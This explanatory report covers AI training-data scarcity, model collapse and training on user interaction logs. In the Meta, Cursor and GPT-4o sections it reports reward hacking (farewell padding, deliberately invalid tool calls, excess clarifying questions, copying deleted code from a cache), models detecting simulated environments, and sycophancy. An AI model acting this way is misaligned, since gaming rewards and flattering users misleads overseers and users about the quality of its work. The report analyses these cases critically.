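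In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) tried to select training data without determining whether a person or a model wrote it. They repeatedly fine-tuned language models on documents from a pool of human text and the models' own output, each time using perplexity to choose the documents that were hardest for the current model to predict. Models trained this way kept most of their variety and did about as well as models trained on human text alone, and sometimes better. The method takes little compute and needs no labels. The test was easy, though, because the pool contained only ordinary documents and model-written continuations of them. Spam and garbled text on the open web are also hard to predict, so a developer would need other filters.

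Finally, developers can buy text. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp is worth $250 million over five years. They doubt that such deals could work for bloggers and small newspapers, which can't each negotiate with every AI company. A licence also doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, which found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

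Together, these alternatives give a well-funded developer a good supply of English text, though none of them replaces the open web of 2021, when a developer could assume that people had written nearly all of it. The second half of premise 2 is therefore weak for English. It is much stronger for languages in which detectors work badly and publishers have little text to sell.

### Whether released models have got worse

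AI models have improved enormously while the web has filled with generated text, so each new model has not simply been worse than the last. But this improvement is a poor test of premise 1, because a product can improve even if its pretraining data gets worse. Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

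The success of deliberate training on synthetic data is also weak evidence about how generated text on the web affects models. Developers who generate their own data can choose the topics and check the answers, whereas generated pages on the web arrive unchecked and unlabelled.

Pretraining loss is a better test, since it leaves out the later stages of training. Developers rarely publish it, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post that proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022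 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

Raschka (2026) took the data as confirmation of the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

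The size of the recent jump may be misleading. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the sudden improvement is OpenAI catching up. But even if this is right, the newer models predict text better than models that OpenAI trained when the web was cleaner.

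OpenAI's measurements cover only the company's own code, which is a more serious limitation for the question of collapse. A model could get steadily better at predicting Python while losing its knowledge of Welsh proverbs. And if AI wrote some of the test code, training on a lot of generated code might even improve a model's predictions on the test.

A falling loss also can't show how far the loss would have fallen with cleaner data. This matters for the milder kind of collapse that Dohmatob and colleagues described, in which extra data stops helping. Generated text may be making OpenAI's training data less useful while better methods and more computing power make up for it, and the company's chart would look the same either way.

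Generated pages can also affect a model without retraining. Over many rounds, Druck and Smith had models answer a question from a set of web pages and turn an answer into an article, then added the article to the set. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time, and a single article of its own could be enough to start this process. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

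In the most realistic version, a search tool chose from a growing pool that still contained the original pages, and about three-quarters of simulations by the same model collapsed. But the pool received no new human-written pages, unlike the real web, so the result shows a risk rather than ChatGPT's current behaviour. Better pretraining data wouldn't obviously remove that risk, because the narrowing comes from what the model reads when it answers.

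### Where harm would show first

If collapse has begun, it should be easiest to see in the tail of the distribution, where the rarest kinds of text are. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that speakers of less common languages will suffer most, because little real text in those languages is online and generated text can easily swamp it. They expect models to become narrower while remaining fluent.

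They also expect that improving models will take more data. Using Dohmatob and colleagues' simplified model, they calculate that cutting the error to a tenth normally takes 10 times as much data, but 100 times as much if 10% of it is synthetic. A company with a huge English archive may have enough, but a small team building a model for an African language probably doesn't, and buying human text would be difficult. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write a typical training set would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

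This argument rests on theory and small experiments and includes no evidence that a released model has lost a language. On the web, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of non-English pages contain AI text, about half the share for English. But that average combines large and tiny languages, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of their detector tests covered. It therefore isn't enough to tell whether generated text is swamping any particular small language.

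Dolezal and colleagues found signs of narrowing in the text itself. Pages that AI had written or helped to write were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and similarity across the web tended to be higher in months with more AI text. They found no significant drop in factual accuracy or in variety of style. However, their sample was all English, and they studied the text that future models may learn from, whereas Jarvis and colleagues are worried about the models.

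A convincing test for harm would measure successive models on human text written before 2022, with separate results for each language and for rare topics. OpenAI's published loss figures can't be used for this, and the lack of visible harm in code and English is only weak evidence that there is none in Zulu.

### Questions that no longer reach the open web

The open web is becoming less valuable to developers for a second reason, unrelated to collapse. Many people now ask chatbots the questions they used to ask on public forums, where other people answered and anyone could read the answers.

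The best-studied case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites. The remaining posts got similar scores from readers, so ChatGPT was evidently not replacing only low-quality posts.

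The decline has gone much further since. Programmers asked about 200,000 questions a month at the site's peak in 2014, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. ChatGPT isn't responsible for all of this, because activity was already falling before 2022. The raw counts also can't isolate ChatGPT's effect, since they lack the comparison sites that made the 2024 estimate persuasive.

Sadeddine and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen to publishers. If people get their answers from a model, they stop visiting the sites the answers came from. The sites then lose advertising income or donations, and their owners have less reason to write anything new. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), asking what would feed future models if people stopped creating knowledge independently of them.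 Neither offers measurements of how much writing has been lost this way.

When a programmer asks ChatGPT about a new bug instead of posting on a public forum, OpenAI has the question and the public doesn't. That makes OpenAI's logs more valuable relative to what its rivals can scrape, which supports the claim that interaction data is a competitive asset. Everyone else who might have found the thread loses out. The log also doesn't fully replace the thread, because it usually lacks an answer from another programmer who had already fixed the bug.

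### How much public human text is left

Developers may run short of public human text even if they can filter out generated text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. Their 2024 revision was much less pessimistic, because filtered web pages had proved more useful than expected and models could train on the same text several times. They estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and predicted that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

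The old figures are still cited. Gambetta and colleagues put the stock of high-quality human text at 17 trillion tokens, growing by 4–5% a year, figures that probably come from the 2022 version. At that rate people would add less than a trillion tokens a year, under a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The disagreement over the total is mainly about how much ordinary web text is good enough to use.

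OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show how close the company is to the limit. Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress by itself, since developers could still generate data or learn more from each token. The estimate of the limit covers only public text, not private chats. A developer that had used up the public text would have a reason to want private chats even if model collapse had never been discovered.

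## How models learn from conversations, edits and clicks

Good evidence supports premise 3, that developers can improve models by training them on interaction logs. Meta, Tencent and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have each trained models on their users' reactions and then measured better reactions to the new models. Academic researchers have also improved small open models with public chat logs. The gains range from barely noticeable to about ten percentage points, and all came from models that had already learned language from other text. The results therefore support the competitive claim more directly than the defence claim.

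### What a log adds

An interaction log contains what someone wanted, in their own words, and some evidence of how they reacted to the result, whereas a web page usually contains a finished text.

People's own requests differ a lot from the tasks researchers write. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a test built from real coding sessions by the company's engineers. The median task description is 390 characters, compared with at least 1,185 in the public coding benchmarks Cursor checked. Yet the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two of those benchmarks. In one task, an engineer points to a stretch of code and asks for a fix because a job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The cause is a bug in a separate build tool that the request doesn't mention.

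A user's reaction can take several forms, and each can teach a model something different:

| Signal | What it can teach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the user liked the answer | Why |
| Rephrased request | That the answer missed something, and perhaps what | Whether the model or the first wording was at fault |
| Correction | What was wrong, and often what should replace it | Whether the user is right |
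| Kept edit | A version good enough to leave in place | Whether a better one exists |
| Undone edit | That the user rejected the change | Why |
| Abandonment | That the user may have given up | Whether they left because they had what they needed |

Ratings are the easiest of these to use, but they are rare. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback. Written reactions are more common. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched 148,715 WildChat conversations in which the user had replied at least once, and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8%. Conversations showing dissatisfaction outnumbered those showing satisfaction by 13,582 to 5,447, probably because people who get what they want often leave without saying so. The 83% in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* is much higher because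 it covers only later messages, when many satisfied users have presumably left.

### Training a reward model on ratings

A developer can use a small number of ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people will react to an answer. The reward model can then score answers that no user has seen.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model at Meta from "Love Reactions", the hearts people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They first compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When someone's rate of giving hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% better, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

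They then collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers raised the share of hearted replies in the data to 10% to give the model enough positive cases. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, which they call P[Love].

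Interaction data can also help developers evaluate a model without changing it. Han and colleagues used the reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate a new version's effect on hearts before releasing it.

During training, a larger Llama 3 model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers updated it towards the answer with the highest combined score. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in a baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

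Han and colleagues then tested the three versions on users, each with at least a million prompts. The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one got 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from about 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The true ranges may be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

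As hearts increased, the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of the aggressive version's replies, up from 0.72%, because people often give hearts to friendly farewells. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

The experiment shows that a company can use recorded reactions, such as hearts, to steer a chatbot towards responses that earn more of them. It doesn't show whether more hearts make people stay longer, and the drop in helpfulness suggests that users didn't clearly benefit.

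### Turning complaints into preference pairs

Shi and colleagues made up for the shortage of ratings by using what people write next. Their method produces preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better:

1. GPT-4 checks each user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error.
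2. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example concise and direct answers.
3. The reply that the user complained about becomes the rejected answer.
4. GPT-4 answers the same prompt again with the summary as its instructions, and this becomes the preferred answer.

The method still depends on some ratings, because GPT-4 derived its list of signs from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. It also makes mistakes. GPT-4's agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other about as closely.

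The result was a dataset of 20,281 pairs. Shi and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on it matched users' preferences better, both on standard benchmarks and on a test that used each user's stated wishes as a checklist. But users contributed only the complaints, and GPT-4 wrote the summaries and the preferred answers. Some of the gain could come from distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

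Wang and colleagues also tested a version without the stronger model's answers. They still used the replies that users had complained about as the rejected answers, but the model being trained wrote the preferred ones after seeing the complaints. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones by minimising −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)). In this formula, r⁺ and r⁻ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers relative to a frozen copy of the model, β scales the gap between them, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

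A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on WildBench, a test made from difficult WildChat requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's, rose from 39.7% to 42.7%.

Wang and colleagues had first trained the model on 491 cases in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after ChatGPT revised its answer. This small set of clear corrections produced 2.3 of the 3.0 points gained on AlpacaEval, but less than half a point of the gain on WildBench.

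Users' thanks were much less useful for training than their complaints. When the researchers used a different method, which treated replies that had satisfied users as the preferred answers, the WildBench score fell to 37.9 after two rounds. They suspect that the fixed set of replies became stale as training went on. Another possible reason is that older versions of ChatGPT wrote those replies, and the Qwen model could already write better ones.

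### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* presents the newest of the three main methods, self-distillation. A chatbot can often fix its answer once the user has complained, so the method trains the model to behave as if it had known about the complaint in advance. Self-distillation needs no ratings, preference pairs or second model.

It uses the triple (x, y, o) of conversation, reply and follow-up. The model goes through y one token at a time and calculates how likely it was to write each token. It then repeats the calculation with o added to the prompt. The difference is the token's advantage:

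A = log [ p(token | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(token | x, earlier tokens) ]

A is positive when the user's message makes a token more likely and negative when it makes the token less likely, and training moves the token's probability in the same direction. The model given the message acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." As an invented illustration, suppose that taking the objection into account raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.50 to 0.02. Their advantages are then about +0.1 and −3.2, so training makes the model slightly more likely to say "YES" and much less likely to continue past it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including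 the correct "YES".

The wording of the second prompt matters because a complaint about wordiness is evidence that the previous answer was wordy. A model that merely guessed what came before the complaint would therefore make wordy answers more likely. The researchers avoid this by describing o as a future message and telling the model to use it as a guide.

Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the previous answer. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages were close to zero, so training would hardly have changed the model. When the user instead followed up by asking for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages.

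The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 interactions. Shi and colleagues had selected these conversations because they included feedback. The researchers also trained one model on 14,000 random WildChat conversations and another to copy ChatGPT's replies in the selected conversations. Besides AlpacaEval, they tested the models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; the difficult mathematics and coding prompts in ArenaHard-v2; and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning.

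| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected chats | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected chats | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, selected chats | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
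| Qwen3-4B, copying replies | 37.9 → 18.9 | 81.9 → 73.2 | 9.0 → 3.1 | 58.1 → 51.2 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, while Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval but scored lower on hard prompts. The researchers suggest that smaller models understand follow-ups less reliably. The largest gain is on a test scored by an AI judge, so it may partly reflect a more agreeable style. Most of the other gains are a point or two. The random chats still helped, but only about half as much on AlpacaEval and IFEval.

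The last row of the table matters most for judging what a log is worth. Qwen3-4B improved when it learned from users' reactions, but became much worse when it learned to copy the chatbot replies in the same conversations. Older models wrote some of those replies, so a log from a better chatbot might do less harm. In this experiment, though, the value came from the human part of the log.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 interactions, it won over 95%. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the comparisons. Real people are probably less consistent than the simulated user.

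### Deciding how widely a complaint applies

A request for "half that length" may mean that the model's answers are generally too long, or that this user is in a hurry. Self-distillation doesn't distinguish between the two. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to separate them in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* by splitting each follow-up into parts and sorting the parts into three groups. A correction of a factual error is a fix, because any good answer to the original request would have been accurate. A request for a kitchen analogy is an optional refinement. A request for an unrelated poem provides no signal about the earlier answer.

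When one of Li and colleagues' models classified the parts of real conversations, it labelled 19% as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as no signal. They use only the fixes to change the model's default behaviour. A separate add-on is trained to detect when an answer needs a refinement, and otherwise leaves the answer unchanged.

The researchers trained Ministral3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 15,000 pieces of real feedback. Its score rose by about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and hardly changed on MMLU-Pro. They also retested ordinary self-distillation on a benchmark with simulated users. Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 49.2 to 49.6, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. The researchers' own method raised the two scores to 55.9 and 53.2. Learning from raw follow-ups can therefore help, but it doesn't help every model on every task.

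### Learning from the code people keep

Programmers often leave behind a working version of the code they wanted, which is more useful than a complaint. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, which suggests code at the cursor as someone types.

Each time a coding assistant makes a suggestion, a system built by Dong and colleagues records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two sections until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The code there at that point is the programmer's final version, whether they accepted, corrected or ignored the suggestion. Another language model trims this version to the length of a reasonable suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal details. The researchers then fine-tune the assistant to suggest the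 final version straight away.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's staff. Of these experiments, this one shows the largest gain from interaction data.

The acceptance rate may have risen partly because the assistant made fewer doubtful suggestions, since its training data included cases where the right choice was to suggest nothing. But the share of all code that came from the assistant also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent, so fewer suggestions can't explain the whole result. The value of the data is harder to separate from that of the engineering, because the team kept improving its selection and filtering throughout the five months.

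Selection was important. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, about 2% of one day's requests. More data did help in a separate Python test, where suggestions generally came closer to a reference version as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

However, the accepted code isn't necessarily better. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final version may be a quick workaround, which the assistant would then learn to suggest to other programmers.

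### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor uses people's reactions to retrain Composer, its coding agent, several times a day, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Composer can search a whole project, edit files and run commands.

Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version of Composer.
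2. It converts their reactions into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to calculate changes to all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps because users are then reacting to the version Cursor is training, or one very close to it. In the WildChat experiments, by contrast, small models learned from complaints about ChatGPT's answers, including complaints about mistakes the small models might not have made.

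Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on users who had let Cursor choose their model. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or margins of error. If the 2.28% increase is relative and users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82.

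The loop also led to two cases of reward hacking. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward function didn't penalize asking too many, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

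Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but a person trying to get work done will object. This is true of some hacks, but Cursor found the excess questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, and Cursor's account mentions no complaints from users. Jackson and colleagues' argument also depends on the reward capturing what people want, and in both cases it didn't.

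### How real users compare with simulated tasks

Most of Composer's ability comes from other training. Cursor built Composer 2 from an open model, Kimi K2.5, by training it on a large amount of code and then on simulated programming tasks. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 44.2 for Composer 1.5.

These scores aren't on the same scale as the share of edits that people keep, and the user test measured an addition to a model that was already good. Even so, the changes of 2–3% look like refinement compared with the 17-point rise from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2, which looks like a new generation of the product. Small gains could add up over many five-hour cycles, but Cursor hasn't published a figure for their long-term effect.

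Cursor uses real people because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The company can copy a programmer's files and tools almost exactly, but a model that plays the programmer will make mistakes about what people want and how they react, and Composer would learn those mistakes. The copied computer also has to be convincing. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model being trained can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment.

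Li and colleagues found some independent evidence that real and simulated users differ. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, explained what was wrong and gave the model something to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97.0% of tasks, but real users did so on only 50.4%. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared similar kinds of task. A model trained only with simulated users therefore gets much clearer feedback than real users will give it. The clearer feedback is also easier to learn from, which makes simulation appealing.

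Cursor uses both. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program passes its original tests. Reward hacking occurred here too. In one case, Composer recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

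Composer 2.5 also learned by a method very similar to self-distillation from follow-ups, but with hints instead of users' messages. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor added a list of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards what it would have done with the list. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of corrections without users, at least for mistakes that the developer can detect itself.

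### Learning from one reaction per task

Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so people will react less often but judge a complete result. In simulated training, an agent can attempt the same task many times and compare the scores, but a real user will usually judge only one attempt.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, propose a way to learn more from a single piece of user feedback. Their system saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. After the user gives feedback, the agent makes seven more attempts in private copies. The original model turns this feedback into a marking scheme and scores the new attempts, and training favours those with higher scores.

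The scores will contain errors, so extra attempts don't always help. Suppose each score is wrong by at most ε, apart from any error that all the attempts share. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring attempt then beats making a single attempt if the best of the group is on average more than 2ε better than a single attempt.

They tested the method on a small Gemma 4 model with 1,800 tasks based on AI research papers. The model's average score on new tasks of the same kind rose from 21.3 to 41.2, compared with 37.0 for ordinary reinforcement learning from one attempt per task. On office tasks, the scores were 40.2 before training, 46.8 with the new method and 44.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new method also did better than self-distillation on the research tasks, and the model's general abilities didn't suffer.

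All the feedback came from a simulated user with a hidden list of criteria that scored and commented on every task. In a shorter test, the method still improved the model when half the feedback was missing, and even when 80% of it was misleading. Tan and colleagues haven't yet tried it with real people, who may move on without giving a score.

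## Where users' reactions mislead a model

The main objection to premise 3 is that a reaction shows whether an answer pleased the user, who may not know whether it was right. A programmer can run a suggested fix and see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually can't check the reply. Training on that person's thanks could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

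The experiments at Meta, Tencent and Cursor don't settle whether premise 3 holds, because all three companies also judged their new models largely by users' reactions. Research with independent measures of success suggests that the premise holds best where users can check the result and can fail badly where they can't.

### Noise in ordinary chat logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found many complaints but little praise. When GPT-4o-mini sorted every follow-up message into praise, complaint or neither, it matched the hand labels only 55% of the time.

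Users also tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised replies came from jailbreaking attempts, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules. They used praise to encourage the model. A developer who rewarded every reply that received a "great job" would reinforce compliance with such requests.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, and fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint, and in the other it saw only the original request. The same stronger model wrote both sets of answers, so the difference between them shows what the complaint added. These are the results for WildChat:

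| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but lowered them on WildBench, whose requests are longer and harder. With LMSYS data, it raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

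Mistral improved mostly by copying a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, whose answers helped it far more than the complaints did. Complaints can still help with hard requests, despite the WildBench result. Wang and colleagues raised a model's WildBench score with WildChat complaints, using a method that also trained the model away from the answers users had rejected.

### Small models that learned every night

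*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from its own work. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model did 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained every night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. The study included 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, and nearly all lasted between 14 days and a year.

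Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what the user asks for. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 13 out of 100 on held-out tasks before any training. After 14 days, its average score depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Evidence the judge used | Simulated user | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | – | Plain-spoken | 14.2 |
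| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | Plain-spoken | 27.0 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | Plain-spoken | 23.1 |
| A fixed rule | Clear praise from the user | Plain-spoken | 41.6 |
| A separate model, version 1 | The user's request and reaction | Plain-spoken | 39.7 |
| A separate model, version 2 | The user's request and reaction | Often polite or vague | 22.5 |
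| The benchmark's own score | The true outcome | Both kinds | 62–63 |

The models that judged themselves improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain. Five of them ran for a year and finished with an average score of 5, compared with 61 for a model trained on true outcomes.

Version 2 of the separate judge failed because it scored failed attempts highly when users were polite about them. In one case, the model bought nothing for a user who wanted loafers, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this the top score with 92% confidence, so the model learned from the attempt as if it had succeeded. Three of the five runs with this judge fell to between 0 and 3 after learning from one to three such failures on the first night, and never recovered.

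Across 97 of the two-week runs, models whose lessons included a larger share of failed attempts tended to finish with lower scores (a correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the runs judged by true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

The first night provides better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven included a failed attempt in the first night's lessons, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that run the model never learned from anything.

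However, the skill was very simple. The successful models had learned to do little more than complete a purchase, and the collapsed ones had mostly stopped buying. A few bad lessons might do less damage to a larger model with a broader task.

### Thanks for failed tasks

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp removed this advantage by moving to τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer.

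By then Kongsilp had built a third version of the judge, which was much better at telling politeness from approval. It correctly identified the customers' sincere thanks as approval, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer told it everything was perfect.

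When trained on customers' reactions, the larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. On airline tasks it fell from 25% to 2%, whereas models trained on true outcomes improved from 28% to 35%. The harm was less clear elsewhere. Training on true outcomes also lowered the larger model's overall success rate, from 23% to 13%, probably because about three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks. The smaller model did slightly worse with true outcomes than with customers' reactions. Each of these figures is an average of only three runs.

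All the users in these experiments were simulated, and real customers may be less polite or may come back angry when they find their flights are still booked. The models were also far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and a larger model may judge its own work better. But even a model that interpreted reactions perfectly couldn't learn from them what the customer never knew.

### The GPT-4o update

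OpenAI had a serious problem with misleading user approval in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

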